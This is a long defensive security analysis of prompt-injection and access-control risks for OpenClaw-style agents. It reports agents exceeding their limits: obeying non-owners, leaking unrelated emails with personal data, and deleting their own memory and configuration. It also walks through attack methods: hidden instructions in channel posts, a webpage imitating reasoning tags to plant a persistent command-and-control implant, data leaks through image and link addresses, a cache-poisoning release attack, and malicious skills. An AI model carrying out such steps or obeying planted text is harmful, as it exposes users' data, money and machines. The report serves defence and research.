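The developers of OpenClaw's 15 separate adapters worked from different platforms' documentation, with different field names, and each had to decide which field identified a person. The readable name is the obvious choice for convenience. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that developers repeated the mistake more because of this arrangement than because of any one developer's carelessness. They propose a shared function for checking senders and a shared interface for verifying webhooks, with a common set of tests.

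OpenClaw has since built something close to the shared sender check. Under its *Channel ingress API*, an adapter supplies facts about the platform, and the core code applies the allowlists and pairing rules. Each identifier gets a grade of verified, asserted, unverified or mutable, from strongest to weakest. The core takes the weaker of the allowlist entry's grade and the sender identifier's grade, and by default requires it to be at least "asserted". A display name graded as mutable therefore fails even if it matches the allowlist entry exactly.

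The core still depends on the adapter for the grade because, as OpenClaw acknowledges, only the channel plugin can observe how the platform authenticated a sender. A developer who grades a changeable name as "asserted" would bring the old flaw back. But the developer now has to state the grade explicitly, and a reviewer can find it in one place. OpenClaw lists the grading as implemented in the core, but says that not all channels have finished adopting the "verified" grade. It still rates the remaining risk of spoofing as medium, since some platforms offer only weak evidence of identity, such as phone numbers.

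Fixed identifiers don't prevent every mistake in an allowlist check. OSV's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026) describes a check that accepted a conversation's ID instead of requiring a sender's ID, so listing a channel could authorise the people in it to issue commands. GitLab's *Telegram interactive callbacks could skip commands.allowFrom* (2026) describes code that marked users who triggered certain interactive callbacks as authorised before checking the command allowlist. OSV (2026) also records that in BlueBubbles, a channel for Apple's iMessage, an empty allowlist disabled restrictions instead of tightening them. OpenClaw's Telegram adapter now rejects any configuration that combines the allowlist policy with an empty list.

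### Approved accounts and forwarded text

If a thief gets into Ruth's Slack account and messages the agent, Slack sends the gateway a genuine event with a valid signature and Ruth's real user ID. The gateway accepts the event on the false assumption that Ruth wrote the message. The thief can then ask in plain language for anything Ruth could ask for, without needing a prompt injection to make the model disobey her.

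Ruth can also send the agent hostile text herself. If a client sends her a strange document and she pastes it into a message to ask what it means, the client's words reach the model under her ID. OpenClaw's optional filter for quoted messages and thread history works only on text the platform attributes to someone else. It can't separate the pasted paragraphs from Ruth's question, because Slack delivers both as a single message from Ruth.

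## Participants in public channels and other users of a shared agent

Ruth's employees and contractors can put text in front of her agent without passing a sender check. They are legitimate members of the two Slack channels, and the agent reads their posts whenever she asks for a summary. Jin and colleagues describe an attack on this kind of request. They derived it from OpenClaw's design and did not test it.

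1. The attacker posts an ordinary-looking message in a public channel that the user belongs to. The message also contains an instruction that people cannot see.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise recent conversations and make a to-do list.
3. The agent fetches the channel's messages, and the hidden instruction enters the context window with them.
4. The model follows the instruction. It sends the summary to a channel the attacker chose, or copies material from local files into a normal-looking reply.
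5. The user receives a to-do list with nothing odd in it.

Ruth would have little reason to look further, because she got the list she asked for. If she opened the agent's transcript, she would see the extra message. The contractors can see only one of the two channels, so a contractor who did this could learn what the employees were discussing in the other.

Jin and colleagues cite an audit by Chen and colleagues in which OpenClaw withstood 57% of the prompt injection cases. The audit had 34 cases in total across six kinds of risk, so that percentage is based on a handful of attempts.

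### Text that people do not see but a model can read

A computer stores a message as a sequence of numbered characters, and the chat app determines how each one looks on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, includes characters with no visible shape, such as those that control the direction of text. Software converts the stored characters, not the displayed message, into tokens for the model, and the invisible characters can survive the conversion. Whether a model can interpret them depends on how it splits text into tokens and on its training.

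Formatting can have the same effect. If a platform lets people write in tiny letters or in the background colour, a reader sees blank space, but a program that fetches the text usually gets the words without their size or colour.

An operator can remove invisible characters with ordinary code before the model reads the message. This doesn't remove instructions that people can see but don't read, such as a line of Morse code or the hundredth message in a busy channel. Ruth asks for a summary because she doesn't want to read everything, so she may miss even an instruction written in plain language.

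### Channel topics in the system prompt

OpenClaw could once copy a Slack channel's topic and description into the system prompt, according to GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026). Models learn to give system text more weight than tool results, so someone who could edit the topic could write with more apparent authority than someone who posted a message. A topic also stays in place until somebody changes it.

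The advisory's title calls this "Remote Code Execution", but OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) gives it a low score of 3.7 out of 10. The score assumes that the attacker already has an account, that the attack requires a user to act, and that the harm is limited. To run code, the attacker would also need the model to follow instructions in the topic and the agent to have a tool that executes commands. Ruth's agent has such a tool and can use it without approval, so the low score probably understates her risk. NIST's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* lists versions up to 2026.2.2 as affected, and version 2026.2.3 contains the fix.

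When someone clicks a button or submits a form in Slack, Slack sends an event to OpenClaw's gateway. GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026) describes a flaw that let OpenClaw accept some of these events before fully checking the sender. A workspace member whom the operator had not authorised could then add system-event text to an active session. The flaw did not by itself let in people from outside the workspace or give anyone control of the computer.

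### An issue title and an unauthorised release of Cline

Many software projects have a public issue tracker, where anyone with a free account can report a bug. On 21 December 2025 the developers of Cline, a coding agent, set up a second AI agent to sort new issues on their GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this agent ran on Claude, any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and it could execute commands on its host machine.

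The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he explains that the issue's title went straight into the model's prompt. An attacker could disguise an instruction in the title as a routine setup step and get the agent to install a package containing the attacker's code. The agent had narrow permissions on GitHub, but its machine and the job that published Cline's nightly versions shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs. The attacker's code could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

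Khan tried the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time. In the contest that OpenClaw cites, attacks on the same model succeeded 0.5% of the time across many different scenarios. Khan had to get a single ordinary-looking command past an agent that already ran commands as part of its job. He doesn't report how many attempts he made, so we can't compare success rates, but his result is a good reason not to apply the contest's figure to a particular deployment.

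Cline's developers did not act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February. They then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the token that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of the tool, which remained the current release for about eight hours. Its only functional change was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline found no malicious code in the package and no sign that anyone had taken user data.

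The evidence that the attacker obtained the token through an issue title is strong but indirect. Khan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route but is not certain. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, is more confident because he found a deleted issue in a public archive whose title contained an instruction to the agent. The issue was dated 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. Bargury thinks the attacker copied the instruction from a public repository where Khan had been testing, and was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration.

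Cline has dropped AI issue sorting, and its developers plan to give any future automation read-only access and no command line. They describe the old setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The comparison is fair, since an issue tracker has no allowlist and the agent read every new issue automatically.

### A public reply that moved money

An agent's posts on a social network can also act as instructions to another agent. Grok, a chatbot, answers users' posts on X, and Bankrbot, an agent, carries out cryptocurrency transactions at X users' request. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent an attacker three billion DRB tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000.

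CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the exchange from posts on X. The attacker wrote to Grok in Morse code. Grok decoded the message and posted the result, a plain instruction, tagging Bankrbot, to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated the post as a command. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had first given the wallet a membership token that enabled Bankrbot's full transfer functions, and that the post that prompted Grok later disappeared.

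The use of Morse code is therefore less certain than the prompt injection itself. BeInCrypto quotes a statement from the team behind Bankrbot confirming that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the transfer instruction. The team also says that Grok had a wallet because Bankr creates one for every X account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

A stricter sender check would not have stopped the transfer, because the instruction came from Grok's account. Grok only wrote a post decoding a puzzle, which would have been harmless if another agent had not accepted posts as payment orders. An operator therefore has to consider which other systems act on what its agent publishes, including any that the operator never chose to connect.

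### What separate sessions leave shared

With a shared agent, the possible attacker is someone whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. OpenClaw's first protection between users is to keep their conversations in separate sessions, which it does by default for groups and channels but not for direct messages. OpenClaw's *Session management* warns operators with several users that this default could let one user see another's private messages, and recommends a separate session for each sender on each channel. Since at least May 2026, the command-line setup has selected the recommended option for new OpenClaw users who haven't set one themselves.

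Users of a shared agent can lose privacy even when no one attacks them. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a student asks a laboratory's shared agent to remember a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. When another student later asks who is free on Friday, the first student's appointment can affect the answer.

Separate sessions divide less than users might expect.

| Part of the system | With a separate session for each sender |
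|---|---|
| Conversation history that the model reads | Separate |
| Memory files in the agent's workspace | Shared |
| Stored transcripts | Open to the agent's session tools by default |
| Files, credentials and connected accounts | Shared |
| Tools, including commands on the computer | Shared |

OpenClaw's session tools let an agent list, search and read stored conversations. By default, they can access every session on the gateway, so an agent running outside a sandbox can read other users' transcripts. Operators can restrict this access. Putting an agent in a sandbox limits what that agent can read, but does not stop agents outside the sandbox from reading its conversations.

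Giving each channel its own session also doesn't separate the people within a channel. If a contractor mentions Ruth's agent in the second channel in the morning, that message is still in the session history when an employee asks the agent something there in the afternoon.

The shared tools are a bigger problem than the shared history. A contractor could mention the agent and ask what a certain client's last email said. The request contains no hidden text, and Ruth's settings allow the contractor to make it. The agent can open the mailbox, so only the model's judgement can prevent it from revealing the email. OpenClaw's maintainers call this shared "delegated tool authority", meaning that everyone who can message the agent can direct it to use the same permissions.

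### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how reliable that judgement is. They placed six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted use of the command line. Each agent had an owner, and the study calls everyone without administrative authority over an agent a non-owner.

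The agents carried out most non-owner requests that did not look harmful. They ran commands, listed files and transferred data for people who had no connection to the owner. One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked an agent for a table of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number that the team had planted in an email. When the researcher asked for the emails themselves, the agent sent them without redacting the number or the bank details.

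Non-owners could also use up the owner's resources. One sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the mail server stopped working. Another told two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. Their conversation used around 60,000 tokens, which would have cost little. A request to monitor a file led the agent to start two background programs on the owner's server with no stopping condition.

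An agent named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained, rejected every remedy it offered as too small, and pressed the agent for more. In response, the agent deleted names from its memory and finally agreed to leave the server, but its owner told it to stay.

Messages that looked like attacks were much less successful. An agent refused instructions in encoded text and in an image, along with more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags. It decoded the text, as Grok had done, but recognized an attempt to extract data and declined to post the result. Someone already in the channel may well have more success with a reasonable-sounding request than with a disguised one.

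Session boundaries sometimes helped the attacker. After an agent refused a researcher's request, the researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong. In a new private channel, the agent lacked the earlier history that had given it reason for suspicion, so it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and configuration files when asked.

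Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen. They did not estimate how often they happen or document every failed attempt. Behaviour varied even between agents running the same model: when a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, one complied and the other refused. A careful operator would restrict the agents' tools, but the team did not. The study is therefore better evidence about the models' judgement than about how much protection a well-configured OpenClaw can give.

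### One trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw's maintainers do not support sharing an agent in this way. Their rule is one trust boundary per gateway, so people who don't trust each other need separate gateways with separate credentials, and ideally separate machines or separate user accounts on the same machine.

The argument for the rule is that an agent running commands outside a sandbox has the rights of the computer account it runs under, so it can read whatever that account can read. Hiding Alice's conversation from Bob inside the gateway is little use if Bob can get the agent to open the file that contains it. Operating systems already keep accounts apart without relying on a model to decide who should see what. The maintainers accept that separate sessions help privacy, but they don't want operators to mistake them for a security barrier. They take the same view of the named roles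 that limit what each teammate's connection can do, describing the roles as guardrails for collaboration.

This argument about where to enforce a limit is sound, but it suits a personal assistant better than a workplace agent. In May 2026 OpenClaw's guidance assumed a personal assistant with a single user. By September the maintainers had reworded it to support group chats and teams within one boundary. They consider a company agent acceptable if all its users trust each other and it handles only business. They advise running it on a dedicated machine with its own accounts, and never signing it in to anyone's personal accounts.

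Members of a team rarely trust one another with everything. Ruth's employees can all see the project files, but she wouldn't show them one another's salaries. Trust also changes when someone hands in their notice or a client joins a channel as a guest, and the gateway can't detect this. Group chats add people who aren't the agent's users but whose messages it reads.

For users outside the boundary, OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes "cells", each a complete installation in its own container with its own credentials, workspace and channel accounts. The software for managing cells is still experimental. Ruth could get much the same result by manually setting up a second gateway on another machine. It would serve only the contractors' channel and have the shared project files but no access to her mailbox. If a contractor asked that agent for a client's email, it couldn't retrieve it,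 even if the model tried to. Ruth would have to maintain two installations. She would also have to stop her own agent from reading the contractors' channel, or their posts would still reach the agent that can open her mailbox.

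## Authors of webpages, documents and emails the agent reads

Even if Ruth gave her contractors a separate gateway, strangers could still write to the practice's mailbox. An attacker needs no Slack account, no connection to the gateway and no contact with Ruth, only to leave text that her agent will read while doing a job for her. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise any agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

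### From planted text to a tool call

Suppose a stranger wants the drawings for a house that the practice is designing. The stranger has to put text where the agent will read it, and the obvious place is the mailbox. The stranger poses as a planning consultant and emails to ask for the latest drawings, adding a paragraph that tells any software handling the message to send them.

The agent then has to retrieve the text. Each new email starts a run, so the stranger's message soon reaches the model.

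Next, the text has to get the model to act. One way is to look relevant to the agent's job. An architecture practice's agent handles many genuine requests for drawings, so a malicious request can look like routine work. In Shapira and colleagues' study, agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who had no connection to their owners. The text can also look authoritative by imitating the user, the system prompt or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker largely by style, which explains why this can work even inside a page that OpenClaw has labelled as untrusted.

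If the attacker's text works, the model requests a tool call. Until then the attacker has changed only the model's input, and the harm begins when the runtime carries out the request. Ruth's agent can search the office computer for the drawings and attach them to a reply, and her settings allow both steps.

An agent can also leak data without any tool for sending messages. When a program opens a web address, the server's owner can read that address in a log. An attacker can therefore inject an instruction to add a client's name to the end of an address on the attacker's server and open it. In the agent's transcript, this would look like harmless reading of a webpage.

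Some attackers don't need the agent to send them anything. If it follows an instruction to delete a project folder or change the bank details on a draft invoice, the damage happens inside the practice.

### How the agent comes to read each kind of material

Webpages, emails, documents and images can all contain the same sentence. They differ in what the attacker must do to get it read.

| Material | What the attacker needs | What leads the agent to read it |
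|---|---|---|
| Email | The address | Nothing more if incoming mail starts a run; otherwise a search or summary that includes the message |
| Webpage | A site, or somewhere to post on another person's site | A search result, a link or a request from the user |
| Shared document | A way into the user's files, such as an attachment, a shared folder or a code repository | A task about the document, or a search that finds a passage in it |
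| Image | A webpage, email or document to put it in | A model that accepts images, or an agent that works from screenshots |

Email gives the attacker the most control over who reads the text and when. The author of a webpage usually has to wait for a task that leads there, but can improve the odds by posting a comment or review on a page that agents already visit. (A webpage can also attack the gateway with a script, which works through the user's browser and doesn't need to fool a model.)

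Documents can take much longer to have an effect. A supplier's PDF could sit in a project folder for months before an employee asks the agent to compare quotes. By then nobody may remember who sent it, and the agent will find it among the practice's own files.

Instructions in an image get past any filter that inspects only text. They are a particular problem for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, because these agents take screenshots to see what to click. A screenshot may include an advert or a stranger's comment next to the button the agent needs.

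### The HiddenLayer webpage

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a webpage that took control of an OpenClaw agent when a user asked the agent to summarize the page. The researchers, who work at the security company HiddenLayer, built the page as a demonstration.

OpenClaw's system prompt told the model to put its reasoning between particular tags. McCauley and colleagues copied those tags into their page so that their text looked like the model's own earlier reasoning. This made the attack more reliable and let them use a much simpler instruction. They don't give a success rate, but their explanation fits Ye and colleagues' experiment with fabricated reasoning.

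The model then called exec, the tool that runs commands, to download and run a script from the researchers' server. By default, OpenClaw did not require approval for the command or run it in a sandbox.

The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks that the agent checks every 30 minutes by default. The instructions told the agent to check the researchers' server regularly for new tasks and carry them out. OpenClaw also copied the file into the system prompt of every new conversation, so text that had entered as a tool result now had the greater weight of system text. The researchers then used this setup to copy the user's API keys and access tokens, which OpenClaw stored unencrypted in a single file.

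The attack would have continued even if the user had closed the conversation and never opened the page again. MITRE calls the result a "persistent, automated command & control implant". Command and control is the security term for a server through which an attacker directs machines they have already compromised. For the injection itself, MITRE lists two mitigations, which are guardrails that try to catch hostile text and restrictions on the tools an agent can call once it has untrusted data in its context. The restrictions would still work when the guardrails miss something.

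McCauley and colleagues compare the editable system prompt to a problem that operating systems solved long ago. Under a rule called "write xor execute", a program can change a region of memory or run it as code, but not both. Similarly, an agent shouldn't be able to rewrite the files that instruct it unless the user approves the change. This rule would not have stopped the first command, which already had full access to the computer. It would have helped only alongside a sandbox, because a command with the user's full rights can edit any file the user can.

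The demonstration is good evidence of what one successful injection could do under OpenClaw's default settings in February 2026, but not of how often injections succeed.

### EchoLeak, an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could use an email to extract data from Copilot, an attack they named EchoLeak. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

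Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the user's material for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's context window. That material includes emails from strangers. If the search selects one, the model reads it alongside confidential documents, even if the user hasn't opened the email, and the email can contain instructions about what to do with those documents.

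The instructions told the model to put private data into the address of a link. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. In the usual version, the data is sent when the user clicks the link. EchoLeak needed no click because it used an image, and the application fetched images automatically, sending each image's full address in the request.

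*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past Microsoft's defences. It evaded a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions, and then a filter that removed suspicious links. The image request also had to go through a Microsoft service that the application's security rules trusted. Each defence was of some use, but the attacker could deal with them one at a time, and a single email got past them all.

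Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that there was no evidence of malicious use and that customers didn't need to do anything. EchoLeak might have counted as a vulnerability even under OpenClaw's reporting rule, since it bypassed a link filter and the rules for loading images.

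The two attacks did different damage because the two products had different tools. The attack on Copilot exposed data that Copilot could read. OpenClaw also had a command line, so the attack through the HiddenLayer page could take over the computer.

### What tests of current models measure

The usual test gives an agent an ordinary task, puts a hostile instruction in the output of one of its tools and checks whether the agent carries out the instruction. Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, established this method using simulated tools. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) consider many existing evaluations too small, too artificial or too narrow in the channels they cover. Their benchmark, LivePI, runs agents such as OpenClaw in a controlled setting that resembles real use. It covers seven kinds of input, including emails, downloaded files, webpages, code repositories and group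 chats, and combines twelve families of attack with five malicious goals.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, maintains a benchmark built from public competitions like the one OpenClaw cites. It developed the benchmark with model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The 2026 version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The attacks try to cause harmful actions such as leaking private data, destroying files and making payments. Anthropic's card gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

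| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models in the comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with attacks succeeding 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts. Most of the rest had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, and the other models might have had such protections, so the comparison doesn't appear to favour Anthropic in that respect. For Fable 5.1, the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% against agents using a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools.

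These percentages can go out of date even when a model doesn't change. In July 2026 The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Other details of the test changed too, but newer attacks probably account for some of the increase.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results from August 2026 for direct and indirect injection against three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with an automated attacker, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The gap suggests that someone who writes a webpage is more likely to succeed than someone who messages the model, though the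 comparison is inexact because the two tests used different attacks. OpenAI describes a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol.

Fixed collections of attacks favour the defender, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through training and search. For its browser test, Anthropic took attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and tried them on newer models. The next table gives the results for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since upgraded (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). "Scenarios" is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

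| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, Shade | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks made for Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

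In the two coding tests, Fable 5.1 often wasn't the model that answered. A classifier looks for requests related to hacking, and when it blocks one, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In both tests, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in the test with the stronger attacker, and none of those attacks succeeded. However, the classifier may have diverted the requests that would have been hardest for Fable 5.1 to resist, so those 2,826 may not be a fair sample.

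A safeguard against one kind of misuse had therefore made another kind of attack easier. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The higher figure is the relevant one for users of the product, because they get the combined system.

All these tests measure what happens once the model has encountered the hostile text. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the agent would always come across the attack. The percentages therefore don't measure how hard it is for an attacker to get an agent to open the page.

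### Why repeated attempts succeed more often

Suppose Ruth's agent reads 200 hostile pages, each with the 0.5% chance of success from the contest that OpenClaw cites. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is the remaining 63%:

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

All 200 pages in this calculation are hostile. If, for illustration, only one page in a thousand were hostile, an agent that read 200 pages would face about a 0.1% chance of a successful attack. An agent that mostly reads well-known reference sites faces much less risk than one that opens every email from strangers.

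Repeated attempts help the attacker. A model's output varies from run to run, so an instruction that fails once may work on another attempt. An attacker who can observe the failures can also learn from them and write a better instruction. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually get fewer attempts than Shade, because repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Attempts are not independent, though. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 independent attempts at that rate, at least one would almost certainly succeed, but the reported success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

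The likely explanation is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard. In the first coding test in the table, attempts succeeded 9.26% of the time on average, yet all 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 scenarios. With Opus 5 in a graphical interface, Shade succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. An operator can't tell from an average whether their own agent resembles the easy cases or the hard ones.

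The rate that matters depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one email to a thousand similar agents cares about the single-attempt rate, because a 0.5% success rate would produce about five victims. A competitor who wants only Ruth's drawings would care more about the chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts.

### Marking, training and classifiers

OpenClaw's boundary markers are a form of spotlighting, the simplest defence that applies specifically to this route. When HiddenLayer examined OpenClaw in February 2026, the markers were fixed phrases. A webpage's author could write the closing marker in the middle of the page to make the text after it appear to come from outside the untrusted section. OpenClaw's code removed exact copies of the markers to prevent this, but McCauley and colleagues found that slightly altered copies survived and that the model could treat them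 as real. OpenClaw also marked only some outside material, such as Gmail messages and pages from its fetching tool.

Developers can improve on fixed phrases by generating a random string for each document and including it in both markers. A page's author can't know the string in advance, so they can't write a matching end marker. This solves the copying problem for any program that checks for an exact match. A language model doesn't check this way, so a convincing imitation without the right string may still affect it. Random boundaries also wouldn't have changed the reasoning tags that the HiddenLayer page imitated. They are still worth using because they add almost no overhead.

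Developers train models to resist injections by showing them many examples and rewarding them for continuing with the user's task. Most of the difference between models in these tests presumably comes from training, since they faced the same attacks. More capable models are not always more resistant. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5, when both models used extended reasoning and had no injection safeguards. With reasoning turned off, the rate rose to 40.30% for Sonnet 5 and fell slightly for Opus 5. Operators therefore can't assume that the newest or largest model is the safest.

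A model that improves on injection tests can still get worse in other areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that the newer model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Classifiers are separate models that look for attacks. Anthropic uses one kind, which it calls probes, to inspect tool results before the main model acts on them. In a setting called auto mode, another classifier checks the tool calls the model requests and blocks dangerous ones. An attack then has to look harmless when it arrives and lead to an action that also looks harmless. In the browser test, auto mode reduced the attack success rate to zero for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but one attack on Fable 5 still succeeded.

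That result is encouraging, but nobody had designed the attacks to get past auto mode. The coding tests are less encouraging. Probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. With Sonnet 5, the probes only reduced the rate from 19.47% to 15.76%.

McCauley and colleagues recommend classifiers over lists of forbidden phrases, which attackers can easily evade by rewording. They warn that when a general-purpose language model acts as the judge, the attack can include instructions for the judge too. In February, OpenClaw lacked even a single point where a developer could add a classifier to check all the text, because its code called the language model from several places.

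### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a defence against existing attacks, which makes it look better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The defences covered prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to break its own safety rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero.

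The gap arose largely because defenders publish their methods first, and attackers can then study them and try again. EchoLeak followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, since its discoverers worked around filters that Microsoft already had in place.

Testing has improved since then. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic used an attacker that tries many known techniques and combines them, and its September 2026 card reports results with and without safeguards separately. Models have improved too, at least in graphical interfaces. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 0.07% of the time against Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic may have changed the test in between, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

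The success rate of attacks on coding agents still depends heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the newer version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the older version on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this setup a "highly permissive threat model" because Shade was trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas real attackers rarely know how their target works.

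That objection is weaker for OpenClaw than for a company's private agent. Anyone can install OpenClaw, keep its default settings, connect the same model Ruth uses and practise attacking it for as long as they like. They would not have her files or her instructions for sorting mail, but they could find out which emails tend to work before sending her one.

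## Developers of malicious skills, and how a skill takes control

An agent is supposed to follow the instructions in its skills, so the developer of a malicious skill only needs someone to install it. Ruth has never met the developers of her task-list and invoice skills. A stranger who emails her agent, by contrast, has to get the model to treat the email as an instruction.

### What comes with a skill

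A skill is a folder of ordinary files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard in December, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Several dozen agent products now use it, including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, so a malicious skill written for OpenClaw may also work in other agents.

The only required file in a skill folder is SKILL.md. It has a header with the skill's name and description, followed by a body of instructions in plain language. The folder can also contain scripts, templates and further instruction files. The standard includes no check that the body matches the description.

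A skill's description is always in the system prompt, so an instruction hidden in the description can influence an agent that never uses the skill. A developer can also make the description broad enough to match many tasks, so that the model opens the skill's body more often. Scripts are the least visible part of a skill because only their output enters the context window when the agent runs them. The model can therefore act on that output without having seen the code.

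Once OpenClaw loads a skill, it doesn't distinguish the developer's instructions from the operator's. Suwansathit and colleagues compare the loaded text to a system prompt that the operator wrote. Li and colleagues agree that skills have this authority but note that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and a user's request. A skill therefore doesn't completely control the model, but it starts with much more authority than a webpage that OpenClaw has marked as untrusted.

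Skills also get the agent's permissions. According to the security company Snyk, the permissions an OpenClaw skill inherits include access to the command line, files and stored credentials. With Ruth's settings, the invoice script can read any file that her account on the office desktop can read, including files unrelated to invoices. The standard lets a developer list the tools a skill needs, but it doesn't require agents to enforce the list. Claude Code applies the list, but Anthropic's software kit for building other agents doesn't.

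Ruth agreed to all this once, when she installed the skill. Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user thinks they are approving and what the skill can do. This gap is as wide for a skill that reads invoices as for one that manages the whole computer.

### Instructions, scripts and requests to the user

A malicious developer can misdirect the agent, run code or persuade the user to run something. One skill can combine these methods, but different defences apply to each.

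| Method | Who or what carries out the harmful step | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that misdirect the agent | The agent, with its ordinary tools | The instructions |
| Code that runs | A script that the agent starts | Usually only the script's output |
| Text that persuades the user | The user, outside the agent | The request, but not the program the user runs |

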